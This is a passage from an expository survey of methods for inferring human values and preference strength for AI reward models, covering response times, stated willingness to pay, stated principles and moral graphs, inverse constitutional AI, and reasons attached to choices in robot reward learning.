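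Response times can help because people usually decide faster when one option is much better. Suppose a patient's lead for A over B varies from moment to moment, and is negative when she favours B. If larger leads in either direction always produce faster answers, picks of A within a given time limit come from moments when her lead was above some value v. Picks of B within the same limit come from moments when it was below −v. Her average lead is

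∫₀^∞ [P(lead > v) − P(lead < −v)] dv.

If A is ahead of B at every time limit, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average can't be negative either. We don't need to know the shape of the noise or exactly how strength affects speed.

The table shows two patients who both pick A 60% of the time.

| Time limit | First patient picks A | First patient picks B | Second patient picks A | Second patient picks B |
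|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20% | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| 5 seconds | 45% | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| None | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

If A is also ahead at every other time limit, the first patient prefers A on average. We can't tell which option the second prefers on average. Her picks of B are faster, so they come from moments of stronger preference, which may or may not outweigh her more frequent picks of A. Similarly, an economist who timed the choices between the gamble and the certain payment would avoid wrongly concluding that the person prefers the payment, but would not learn that the gamble is better on average.

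Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that this test always finds the preferred option if the noise is symmetric. The Bradley–Terry model assumes symmetric noise, so an economist who accepts that model can rely on the test.

Assuming symmetry also lets us compare options that the person has never compared directly. If a patient picks draft C over A slowly but C over B quickly, C's lead over A must be smaller than its lead over B, so she prefers A to B. If she picks C with probability p, the right measure of speed is the time within which she makes the fastest (1 − p)/p of her picks of C, not her average time. That is the fastest 67% if she picks C 60% of the time, and the fastest 25% if she picks it 80% of the time. With symmetric noise, C's lead at that time is exactly twice its average lead, which makes the times comparable across pairs.

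### Evidence that builds up over time

Recent machine learning methods assume more about how people decide. They use a *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence for one option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a barrier and the person chooses. The evidence drifts towards A at a rate equal to A's lead, d. The height of the barrier, a, represents how cautious the person is. The model gives

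P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ad)) and average time = a·tanh(ad) / d.

If we ignore the times, this is a Bradley–Terry model. The table shows what the times add when the barrier is 1.

| Lead | Chance of picking the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 99.99999% | 0.125 |

We would need thousands of answers to distinguish a lead of 4 from a lead of 8 by choices alone, but the average response time at 8 is half that at 4. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Their choices hardly vary, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one.

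To estimate the lead, we count each pick of A as 1 and each pick of B as −1, then divide the average choice by the average time, which gives d/a. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that if scores are a weighted sum of known features, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but much more slowly when response times are included. They tested their method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, while *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* used simulations based on three real datasets. These tests confirm that the methods work well when the model is right, but they don't show how closely people follow it when they read two long chatbot answers. Reading time has nothing to do with the strength of a preference, so we have to subtract it from the total.

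Caution affects the two measures in opposite directions. Suppose two patients have the same lead of 1, but one has a barrier of 1 and the other a barrier of 2. The more cautious patient picks the better option 98% of the time instead of 88%, and takes 1.93 units of time on average instead of 0.76. We would think her preference was twice as strong as the other patient's if we looked only at choices, and half as strong if we divided the average choice by the average time. We can combine the two estimates to cancel out her caution, but only because the model sets the noise in everyone's deliberation to 1. If we doubled a person's lead, barrier and noise together, neither their choices nor their times would change.

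### Asking what an improvement is worth

Developers can also ask people directly how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum had five people label more than 25,000 pairs of answers by stating how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than picking the better answer. In one example, replacing an error message with a proper answer about data structures was worth 6.34, while a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" was worth 0.13.

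Scores trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than scores trained on picks. This is unsurprising, because only the first set of scores was trained on amounts. A better test used pairs of chatbots that differed on just three questions, so that labellers could say which chatbot they preferred overall. The method that used amounts favoured the preferred chatbot in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for the method that used picks. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% for amounts and 33% for picks. Labellers' stated amounts therefore contain some information about how they weigh one question against another.

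The benefit was less clear when Whitfill and Slocum trained full language models on the data. The model trained on amounts favoured the better answer 51.6% of the time, and the one trained on picks 51.1%. When they weighted each pair by its stated value, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. But on differences of style, the model trained on picks did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. This is roughly what we would want from a method that prioritises important questions, though the weaker result on style is a drawback.

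Whitfill and Slocum also found that the amounts were more concentrated around the middle than a logistic distribution, and took this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This argument is weak because the model assumes logistic noise within each comparison but makes no assumption about how leads vary from one pair to the next, so their spelling example is a better objection.

The labellers could name large amounts because they did not have to pay them. The method also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person.

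### Comparing three signals on one dataset

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times, stated strength of preference and agreement between people. The method ranks comparisons by one of these signals, then trains a reward model to score the preferred option further above the other in higher-ranked comparisons. For response times and stated strength, it ranks each person's comparisons separately, because some people read faster or say "clearly better" more readily than others. It uses only the order of the signal values, so a few very slow responses can't distort the result.

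They tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether their preference was clear or slight. The table shows how well the resulting reward models did on RewardBench, a separate test.

| Signal used to rank comparisons | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 78.4% |
| Random order | 76.3% |
| Response time | 74.0% |
| Stated strength | 79.2% |
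| Agreement | 80.0% |

Response times did worse than a random order. On a newer version of the test, stated strength beat the Bradley–Terry model by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and agreement beat it by 3 points.

Response times may still be useful. The recorded times included extra work, such as rating each answer's helpfulness and justifying the choice, so a slow response might only mean that someone wrote a long justification. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, where times did reflect strength of preference, their method needed 61–83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry model to do equally well. But a developer can't assume that the times in a dataset measure how long people took to decide.

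Stated strength of preference was also at a disadvantage. To make a ranking, the method has to pair a clear preference with a slight one from the same person, and a third of comparisons could not be paired. The program treated these as ordinary choices.

Agreement had the advantage of using all four people's judgements, while the other signals used only one person's. It also counted a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as a half, so its success is partly due to stated strength.

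But agreement is a poor measure of how much people care. The agreement score is 0.5 if four people slightly prefer an answer without a typo, but 0 if two clearly prefer a frank answer and two clearly prefer a gentle one. A program that treats this score as strength of preference will give frankness almost no weight, even though everyone may care about it a great deal.

### How far we can trust stated strength

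People seem more likely to repeat a choice when they rated their preference as strong. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) they had called "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) they had called "slightly better". With so few people, this difference could be due to chance. Still, people failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences, which is worrying.

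Khorasani and colleagues found a clearer relationship in HelpSteer3, a larger dataset with ratings from several people. They set aside one person's judgement of a pair and looked at cases where everyone else agreed on the better answer. When the others' preferences were weak on average, the remaining person agreed with them 96% of the time. When the others' preferences were strong, that person agreed in all 2,065 judgements. But Khorasani and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether strong ratings reflect larger leads or only leads that are larger relative to the noise. It also doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equal, or that ratings measure confidence accurately.

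Some ratings may not reflect a preference at all, because people who invent an answer when asked for one can also invent a rating to go with it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent people from the data reversed the majority's judgement about harm on 18.6% of prompts.

### Comparing one person's ratings with another's

People with stable preferences may still use a scale differently from one another. One patient may call every small improvement "much better", while another saves those words for matters of life and death. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid this problem for ratings and response times by ranking each person's comparisons separately, but we can't use these rankings to learn which of the two patients cares more.

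A rich patient may offer more money than a poor one for something they value equally, so money is an imperfect common unit. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for such differences by dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the amounts vary. This doesn't change any one person's preferences, because it multiplies all their scores by the same number. Whitfill and Slocum treat the labels as evidence of what a single developer wants, so they don't try to weigh one person's interests against another's.

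When people want different things, the adjustment can change whose preference wins. Suppose one patient would pay $10 for a frank message, and another would pay $3 for a gentle one. If we add up the dollars, the frank message wins. But if the standard deviations of their amounts are $10 and $1, the adjusted values are 1 and 3, and the gentle message wins. The adjustment is right if the first patient is just richer or tends to name larger amounts, but wrong if that patient cares more about most things.

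We could ask both patients to rate the same reference pair, such as a message with and without a typo, and rescale their answers to match, but this assumes that they care equally about typos. Similarly, using response times assumes that everyone's deliberation is equally noisy, and the theorem on graded answers assumes a shared threshold, so the objection applies to all these signals. It matters less when a chatbot serves one person, because we only need to compare that person's ratings with each other. A developer who wants to average over many people still has to decide how much each person's points count.

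### A more accurate score, but still one score

Even a perfect measure of strength of preference would not separate a person's values. It would give us the exact difference between two overall scores, but we could still split those scores into values in infinitely many ways. For example, the patient who weighs honesty and kindness equally and the one who cares only about "consideration", the sum of the two, both put answer A exactly 1 point ahead of answer B. If they use the scale in the same way, they will give A the same rating and offer the same amount for it. In the drift-diffusion model, they will also take the same time on average if they are equally cautious.

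The strength of a preference is more useful once we have named the values and scored each answer on them. Suppose A has 3 points for honesty and 1 for kindness, B has 1 and 2, and C has 1 and 1. If the patient picks A over B and B over C, we learn only that she gives kindness some weight and honesty more than half as much. If she adds that A's lead over B is as large as B's lead over C, the two weights must be equal. If A's lead is twice as large, honesty must have one and a half times the weight of kindness.

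The strength of a preference can also show that we have missed a value. It would do so for the woman with the food parcels, because her preference for her brother was too weak for someone who cared only about family.

We might learn more from response times if conflict between values slows people down. In the earlier example, A led by 0.05 points for a patient in two comparisons, once with little reason to prefer either answer and once with strong reasons on both sides. The drift-diffusion model predicts the same average time for both comparisons. If she took longer over the second, she might have been torn between two values. But we would need another way to check that the leads were equal, and a program that relied on the model would treat the longer time as a sign that she didn't much care.

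## Stated principles

Ratings and response times can make a person's overall score more accurate, but somebody still has to name the values behind it, and we could ask the person to do that. A *stated principle* is a general claim about what should count, made apart from any single choice. "Be honest with me even when the news is bad" is a stated principle, while "I prefer draft A" is not.

If a patient tells us that she cares about honesty and kindness, we no longer have to wonder whether she instead cares about "consideration" and "bluntness", which explain her choices equally well. We can then use her choices to infer how much weight she gives to honesty and to kindness. A principle can also be about a whole rule rather than a single choice. The woman who wanted her brother and a stranger to get one food parcel each could tell us so, although none of her answers about single parcels revealed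 it.

### Asking for priorities first

Flanigan and Si propose a method called *priority-aware learning*. Researchers first ask a person to describe how a rule should and should not behave, and turn each priority into a formula that scores whole rules. They then ask the person to compare options in single cases, and use the formulas to work out what each answer implies about the weights. They also ask the reason for each answer. If the reason includes a new priority, they add it to the list and reinterpret all the earlier answers.

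Suppose the woman with the food parcels says that the stranger should get 60% of them because he has more children, and that she would also like to help her brother. If we score target shares and family as before, choosing her brother loses an average of 0.2 points on the first priority and gains 0.5 on the second. If the first priority has weight ω, her brother's lead is

0.5(1 − ω) − 0.2ω = 0.5 − 0.7ω.

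If she picks the stranger, and we ignore noise, ω must be above 0.71. One parcel each is the best rule for any weight that high, so a single answer is enough to identify the rule. A program that didn't know her priorities would instead give the stranger both parcels.

We still can't learn the weight of equality from questions about single parcels, but since we know she cares about it, we know to ask about whole rules. If her only priorities are equality and family, and she prefers one parcel each to giving both to her brother, equality must have more than a third of the weight.

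Flanigan and Si have not tested the method on people. They expect the most important priorities to come up first, so even an incomplete list would cover most of the weight. But people may leave out what they take for granted. A patient might ask for honesty and kindness without thinking to add that the dose should be correct.

### Interviews and a moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) interviewed 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, for *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked the participant what a good answer should take into account.

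People often began with slogans or rules. The researchers instructed the chatbot interviewing them to ask what they pay attention to when they make similar choices, when they had lived by the value, or whom they admired for it. The chatbot summarised the answers on a *values card*, a short list of things to pay attention to, which participants could edit until they were satisfied. The cards leave out purely practical criteria. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second check reflects a value.

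GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether each person had become wiser. A value counts as wiser than another in a given context if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows.

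The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, to find the best value for each context. If some participants judge value A wiser than value B, and others judge value D wiser than A, D also gets some credit for A's win over B.

A moral graph contains no weights, so a chatbot can use it to decide which value to follow when advising someone in distress, but not how much honesty to give up for a little more kindness, unless a participant has written a card about that balance. The arrows also depend on majorities, so they hide disagreement between people much as pooled votes on answers do.

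About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought that their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. The arrows formed only one small loop, but they connect at most 3% of the possible pairs of values, so there was little opportunity for loops. In the abortion case, the value expressed most often by women who had considered an abortion rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the process can find expertise, though this result concerns only one value.

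They also showed participants cards from all three requests and asked which would be wise to apply to the request they had picked. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards written for their own request and 38.3% of the others. The values may apply widely, or the cards may be so general that people would approve of them for any request. Neither result shows whether a person's card predicts what that person will choose.

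### Inferring principles from choices

The process took participants a median of 15 minutes, and many existing datasets contain comparisons but no stated principles. Researchers have therefore tried to work backwards from the comparisons. In a method called constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with people's judgements and look for a short list that enables a language model to reproduce them. Their method has five steps:

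1. A language model looks at two answers and a person's choice, and proposes principles that might explain it, such as preferring the more polite answer.
2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each of these principles to every comparison, and either votes for an answer or marks the principle as irrelevant.
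5. The program discards principles that rarely apply or don't help, and keeps those with the most correct votes after subtracting the wrong ones.

Findeis and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The method often produced lists close to the true ones.

Real data are harder to test on, because language models already share many common preferences and can predict people's choices without a list. So the researchers took AlpacaEval, a dataset of human judgements about chatbot answers, and reversed every choice. GPT-4o's choices matched 27% of the reversed choices in a test set of 65 without a list, and 66% with a list inferred from 65 other comparisons. The list must therefore have contained information about the choices that GPT-4o would not have supplied by itself.

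Later versions have improved on this only modestly. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports gains over the original method in every setting, but datasets where the two answers differ subtly remained difficult. Giving the lists to a language model also didn't clearly make it better at following instructions. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) discard weak principles early and rewrite borderline ones after checking where they succeed and fail. Across three datasets and six language models, this raised the share of new choices that the lists predicted correctly from 64.5% to 65.5%.

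### Why different lists fit the same choices

An inferred list of principles comes from people's comparisons, so by itself it can't settle anything the comparisons leave open. For the patient who weighs honesty and kindness equally, "prefer the more considerate answer" and "add up honesty and kindness" fit every choice equally well. A language model may propose the second because it has learned how people usually talk about values. That assumption may be sensible, but it comes from the model rather than the data.

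Lists can also tie because of which answers people happened to compare. If the franker draft is always the shorter one, a preference for frankness and a preference for brevity predict the same choices. A new comparison would help, such as a long frank draft against a short vague one.

Another reason is that a list doesn't specify how to combine its principles. Suppose it contains honesty, kindness and brevity, and the gentle draft is kinder and shorter while the frank draft is more honest. If we choose the draft that more principles favor, we pick the gentle one, but if honesty comes first, we pick the frank one. Two different lists can therefore lead to the same predictions if we combine their principles in different ways.

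To measure how much this matters, Clifford and colleagues gave the same lists to a language model, which could weigh the principles freely, and to a program that counted one vote per principle. The two agreed on 73% of comparisons when using the original lists and 78% when using the improved ones. A language model's success at predicting people's choices may therefore come partly from its own judgement about which principles matter.

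Imperfect predictions make more ties possible. Two lists that each predict 66% of choices might be right about different comparisons, and could agree with each other as little as 32% of the time. Clifford and colleagues found an example of a tie in PRISM, the international dataset of chatbot feedback. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini each produced a list from these data, and the lists predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices, respectively. DeepSeek's list included understanding the user's concern and paying attention to relationships, while GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. The researchers picked this pair because the scores were so close, so it doesn't show how common such ties are.

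### How a biased statement can still help

People's own statements add evidence, even if inaccurate. In *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) work out when statements can make up for what actual choices leave hidden.

A circumstance such as poor health might affect a yes-or-no decision such as whether to stop working. Comparing healthy people with unhealthy ones can be misleading about this effect if some hidden trait affects both health and work.

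| Type | Stops working if healthy | Stops working if in poor health | Share in poor health | Own forecast of stopping if in poor health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys work | 10% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Dislikes work | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

Poor health makes either type 20 percentage points more likely to stop working. But 62% of people in poor health stop, compared with 18% of healthy people. The gap is 44 points rather than 20 because people who dislike work are also more often in poor health.

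Both types overestimate their chance of stopping by 20 points, but we can still tell them apart by their forecasts. Among people who forecast 50%, 10% of the healthy and 30% of the unhealthy stop. Among those who forecast 90%, 50% of the healthy and 70% of the unhealthy stop. Averaging over the two groups gives the correct effect of 20 points.

In general, let D be 1 if a person stops working and 0 otherwise, let x be the person's health, and let p be the forecast. The share of people who would stop if everyone had health x is

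the average over everyone's forecasts p of E[D | x, p].

This works under four conditions:

- The same stable traits drive both the statement and the choice.
- People with different traits give different answers to at least one of the survey questions.
- Once we know a person's traits, their actual circumstances tell us nothing more about how they would choose in any given circumstance.
- People who give each answer include some in every circumstance.

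The first two conditions allow statements to stand in for hidden traits. In Méango and colleagues' notation, a person with traits η gives the answer m(x, η) when asked about circumstance x, and the answers to all the questions together must determine η. We don't need to know the function m, and it can be badly biased. But if people who dislike work want to seem hardworking and also forecast 50%, everyone gives the same answer, and the misleading 44-point gap returns.

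*Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices* (Méango, 2023), an earlier version of this work, shows that we need at least as many questions as there are traits, and that random errors in the answers need not prevent identification. If the statements and choices come from different people, however, we can usually find only a range for the effect.

Méango and colleagues applied the method to data from the US Health and Retirement Study. In 2016, some participants under 65 estimated how likely they were to be working in two years under different states of health. Taken at face value, their answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Both their actual employment by 2018 and the combined estimates implied a smaller effect. Here, the bias in people's forecasts seems to have mattered more than hidden differences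 between the healthy and the unhealthy.

These surveys asked about hypothetical choices instead of principles, but Méango notes that any survey would do if it reveals the traits that drive actual choices. In the town where half the patients preferred frank drafts and half preferred gentle ones, every comparison split 50–50. Suppose we ask each patient for one comparison and also whether doctors should be frank. If one camp says yes and the other says no, the frank draft beats the balanced one 88% of the time among those who say yes and 12% among the rest. One statement and one comparison per person are then enough to find the two camps. If one patient in five gives the other camp's answer, the figures become 73% and 27%, which still reveals the camps but makes them look closer together. If everyone says yes because frankness sounds admirable, we learn nothing from the statement.

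Even when the method works, it recovers how people would choose but doesn't identify the traits. A patient who says yes to frankness might want honesty or just short messages.

### When people don't follow their own principles

Several studies have found that people's general principles are a poor guide to their choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data on 1,396 PRISM participants, who had said how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. These priorities were related to the qualities people perceived in the answers, but revealed little about which concrete features earned high ratings. More specific statements were more useful. People who asked in writing for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even if they had made the request in an earlier conversation.

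*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested how well people's stated priorities predict when they want help from AI. People ranked urgency first, so the researchers gave it 40% of the weight, but it had almost no effect on what people chose.

| Weights | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Based on what people said | 57.7% |
| Equal for all four features | 58.9% |
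| Based on what people chose | 61.3% |

The differences are small, and the best machine learning model reached only 60.5%. The survey also gave only the order of the features, so the researchers had to choose the exact weights. Still, the weights based on people's statements did slightly worse than equal weights.

Part of the problem may be that preferences are hard to put into words. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), as few as two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as the instructions they had written for an AI system. Ellis and Huang attribute much of the gap between the two methods to the difficulty of turning preferences into instructions. People also misjudged which method worked better and often picked the less accurate one, so we can't rely on them to choose the best way of telling us what they want.

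But a gap between principles and choices doesn't show which of them is wrong. If the runner who sleeps through her alarm says she wants to run, her past behaviour will predict what she does tomorrow morning better than her principle will, but that doesn't make sleeping her real value. Her statement is evidence that she is making a mistake when she sleeps in, and we couldn't establish that from her behaviour alone. We still have to assume she means what she says, since she might praise running only because it sounds admirable. These studies give a developer who just wants to predict choices a good reason to prefer choice data, but they are a weaker reason for someone who wants to know what people value.

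### What a principle means, and who is asking

A principle stated in one sentence can be translated into several formulas. Flanigan and Si give the example of someone who wants a rule for emergencies to save as many people as possible. We could score the rule by the fraction of cases in which it saves the larger group, or give it 1 point if it always does and 0 otherwise. A rule that saves the larger group in 99 cases out of 100 scores 0.99 under the first formula and 0 under the second.

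Flanigan and Si reply that people probably don't have exact scores in their minds, and that an approximate list of priorities may still represent a person better than a single score. A program could also keep several formulas and ask for clarification only when they lead to different decisions. For example, it could ask whether one exception in a hundred would be acceptable.

Values cards reduce the ambiguity by adding detail. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards that could all be called honesty. One is about admitting the limits of the evidence, another about avoiding misunderstanding, and the third about speaking in line with one's true self.

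More careful wording doesn't always help, though. Clifford and colleagues had different language models apply the same principles. When two models both rated a principle as relevant, their judgments of which answer it favoured matched only 72% of the time. A single model's judgments matched across repeated runs 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement came from differences between models rather than chance. Rewriting the principles raised agreement between models by less than one percentage point.

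What people say they value may also depend on who is asking. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories in which each change of values looked like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants. Researchers could test this by telling some participants the same story in reverse. The interview may also steer people. Someone who began with "abortion is murder" had to describe what they pay attention to when making choices, and 97% of participants ended up with a values card. There was no correlation between how ideological a participant's first message was and how well they later felt their values represented them. But the format leaves little room for someone who values a rule for its own sake. It may also be poorly suited to priorities about whole rules, such as giving two families equal shares, because these are not things a person can notice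 within a single choice.

### Testing principles and revising them

Researchers can guard against some of these problems by testing principles on choices they did not use to write the list. With one vote per principle, Clifford and colleagues' original lists matched 69.5% of the choices used to build them but only 60.7% of new ones, so part of the apparent fit came from chance patterns in the original choices.

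New choices of the same kind can't show which of two lists of principles is correct if both predict equally well, and they can make a correct principle look useless. Family alone predicts all the woman's answers about single parcels, so a program that kept only the principles that improved its predictions would drop equality. A better test would use questions on which the lists disagree, which in her case means asking her to compare whole rules.

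People can also check the list themselves. Flanigan and Si want people to be able to inspect and correct their priorities and weights. When a principle conflicts with a choice, we can show the person both and ask which one they would change. The runner might keep her principle and call sleeping in a mistake, or she might decide she never much liked running.

People may state or revise their principles to please the interviewer. One safeguard is to have them answer new questions later, with the interviewer absent, choosing questions for which the old and revised principles imply different answers. This would work for a patient who now says that kindness matters more than honesty, but not for the runner, who may be sincere and still turn off the alarm.

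## Explanations for particular choices

An *explanation* is a reason someone gives for a single choice, such as "I picked A because it admits how uncertain the result is". Someone can state a principle without having chosen anything, but an explanation is about options the person has seen. It is most useful when those options differ in several ways.

### Two features that always occur together

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red box. A program can predict these answers perfectly from colour alone, so it may later choose a small red box over a large blue one.

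If the person's choices are a little noisy, as in the Bradley–Terry model, three different sets of values fit the original comparisons equally well.

| What she cares about | Points for large | Points for red | Picks large red over small blue | Picks large blue over small red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only size | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Only colour | 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Mostly size, colour a little | 1.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 73% |

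A million more comparisons of a large red box with a small blue one would not help, because those choices depend only on the sum of the two numbers. But if she adds "because it is larger", and she is right about her reason, we can rule out the second row. We can't rule out the third, since someone who cares about both features may mention only the more important one.

Explanations often leave this kind of gap, because people tend to mention what favoured the option they chose and omit what counted against it. The woman giving out food parcels could truthfully say she picked her brother because he is family, and never mention equality. Similarly, a patient who picks the franker of two drafts may say "because it is more honest" whether or not she also cares about kindness. We could ask her what the other draft had in its favour.

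### Training reward models on reasons

Hwang and colleagues' method, called ReCouPLe, makes a reward model base its scores on the reason a person gives. A language model turns the description of the task into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. Another program learns to turn each clip of the robot's behaviour into a vector φ, and the clip's score is φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

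φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The score splits into two parts in the same way. Training pushes the reason's part to predict the person's choice by itself, and the other part to be about equal for both clips. A penalty stops the reason's part from making up the whole score.

For example, suppose θ is (1, 1) and the reason points along the first axis. One candidate model gives the large red clip the vector (3, 2) and the small blue clip (1, 2). Another gives them (1, 4) and (1, 2). Both models score the clips at 5 and 3, so both give the choice a probability of 88%. In the first model, the whole difference in score comes from the reason's direction. In the second, the clips are equal along that direction, which alone would give the choice a probability of only 50%, so training penalises this model.

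This does not yet connect the word "larger" with size. If the larger object were red in every clip, the program could use the "larger" axis to represent redness and avoid both penalties. ReCouPLe avoids this problem by learning several tasks together. In the main tests, a simulated robot handled one of two cubes. The larger cube was always red when the task was picking up or pulling, and always blue when it was placing or pushing. The reason was the same in every task, so the "larger" axis could not represent redness alone and still fit them all. The improvement therefore depends partly on this variation between tasks, although the models that learned several tasks together without reasons also had this variation.

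The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each model still preferred the correct clip. These are the results for models trained on picking up and placing.

| Method | Picking up | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only, each task separately | 54% | 83% |
| Choices only, both tasks together | 60% | 82% |
| Reasons as an additional training target | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82% | 94% |
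| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63% | 81% |

Collecting more comparisons did not make up for missing reasons. On the picking-up task, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised the accuracy of the joint model without reasons from 57% to 69%, while the strict version of ReCouPLe rose from 73% to 91%. The strict version still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. However, when the models learned all four tasks, it did worse on pulling, scoring 86% compared with 91% for the joint model without reasons.

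The researchers generated the choices in these experiments without human participants, and attached the same true reason, that the cube is larger, to each one. In other tests they drew reasons at random, with better odds for those that contributed most to the winning clip's lead. The results therefore show what a program can do with honest, relevant reasons, but not whether people will supply them.

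The strict version also assumes that anything the person doesn't mention counts equally for both options. This was roughly true of the cubes, but if a patient picked the franker draft for its honesty despite preferring the kindness of the other, the program would wrongly learn that the difference in kindness doesn't matter to her. The looser version only encourages the stated reason to contribute more to the lead than everything else does. It did better in a test with more varied reasons, where the background colour had always indicated which clip was preferred during training. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the looser version got 79% and 90% of comparisons right in two tasks, the strict version 71% and 76%, and the joint model without reasons 37% and 23%.

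In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of 350 comparisons between routes taken by a simulated off-road robot, in which people explained each choice with tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The researchers trained a network to predict both the choices and the tags. They added the reward it produced, with a small weight, to a reward for reaching the goal, and trained a robot on the total. Three raters then compared routes without knowing which method had produced them.

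| What the reward model used | Preferred by raters, weight 0.1 | Preferred by raters, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Choices and a penalty on large or jumpy rewards | 68% | 82% |
| Choices, reasons and the penalty | 67% | 80% |

Reasons helped a great deal compared with choices alone, but the penalty, which contains no information about what anyone values, helped at least as much. Perhaps the reasons mainly kept the network from fitting noise in a small dataset. Nothing in this method forces the reward to depend on the reasons, so the network could identify safe clearance as someone's reason for choosing a route and still score routes by length. The study also did not test features that had always occurred together in training, where reasons should help most.

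### Showing options that separate the features

A simpler remedy is to show the person a large blue box and a small red one and see which she chooses, so that we don't have to trust what she tells us about her reasons. If she cares only about size, roughly two such comparisons are typically enough to favour that explanation over colour by 20 to 1. It takes about 45 comparisons to reach the same odds against the third possibility, that she also cares a little about colour.

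But we have to suspect that colour matters before we can vary it. Some features are also hard to vary separately, as when a more detailed answer is usually longer. And we can't add new options to an existing dataset. An explanation can help in all these cases, and it may mention a feature nobody had considered.

A program can also look for features that need more attention. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who guides a robot arm as it carries coffee across a table. She has to keep the cup upright, stay low, and avoid both a laptop and a person. If the distance to the laptop varies widely between her demonstrations, she may not care about it, or she may have been too busy with the cup. In their model, the chance of a particular movement is proportional to

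exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …),

where φ measures a feature, θ is how much she values it, and β is how much attention she pays to it. Only the product βθ affects her behaviour, so if she pays no attention to the laptop, any value of θ fits.

Their program compares how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations with how much it varies across those of simulated people who do or don't attend to it. The robot then names the feature that seems neglected and asks for new demonstrations. Here it is the robot that explains what it is unsure about, and the person responds by moving the arm.

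Twelve people tried this with a real robot. When it named the neglected feature, their new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward got worse by 0.018 when they got no guidance, and by 0.016 when they only watched the robot's current attempt. However, the program gave the named feature extra weight only in the first condition. When the researchers used the same weighting in all three, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from using information about what people were trying to demonstrate. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce their workload, and only five of the twelve liked this method best.

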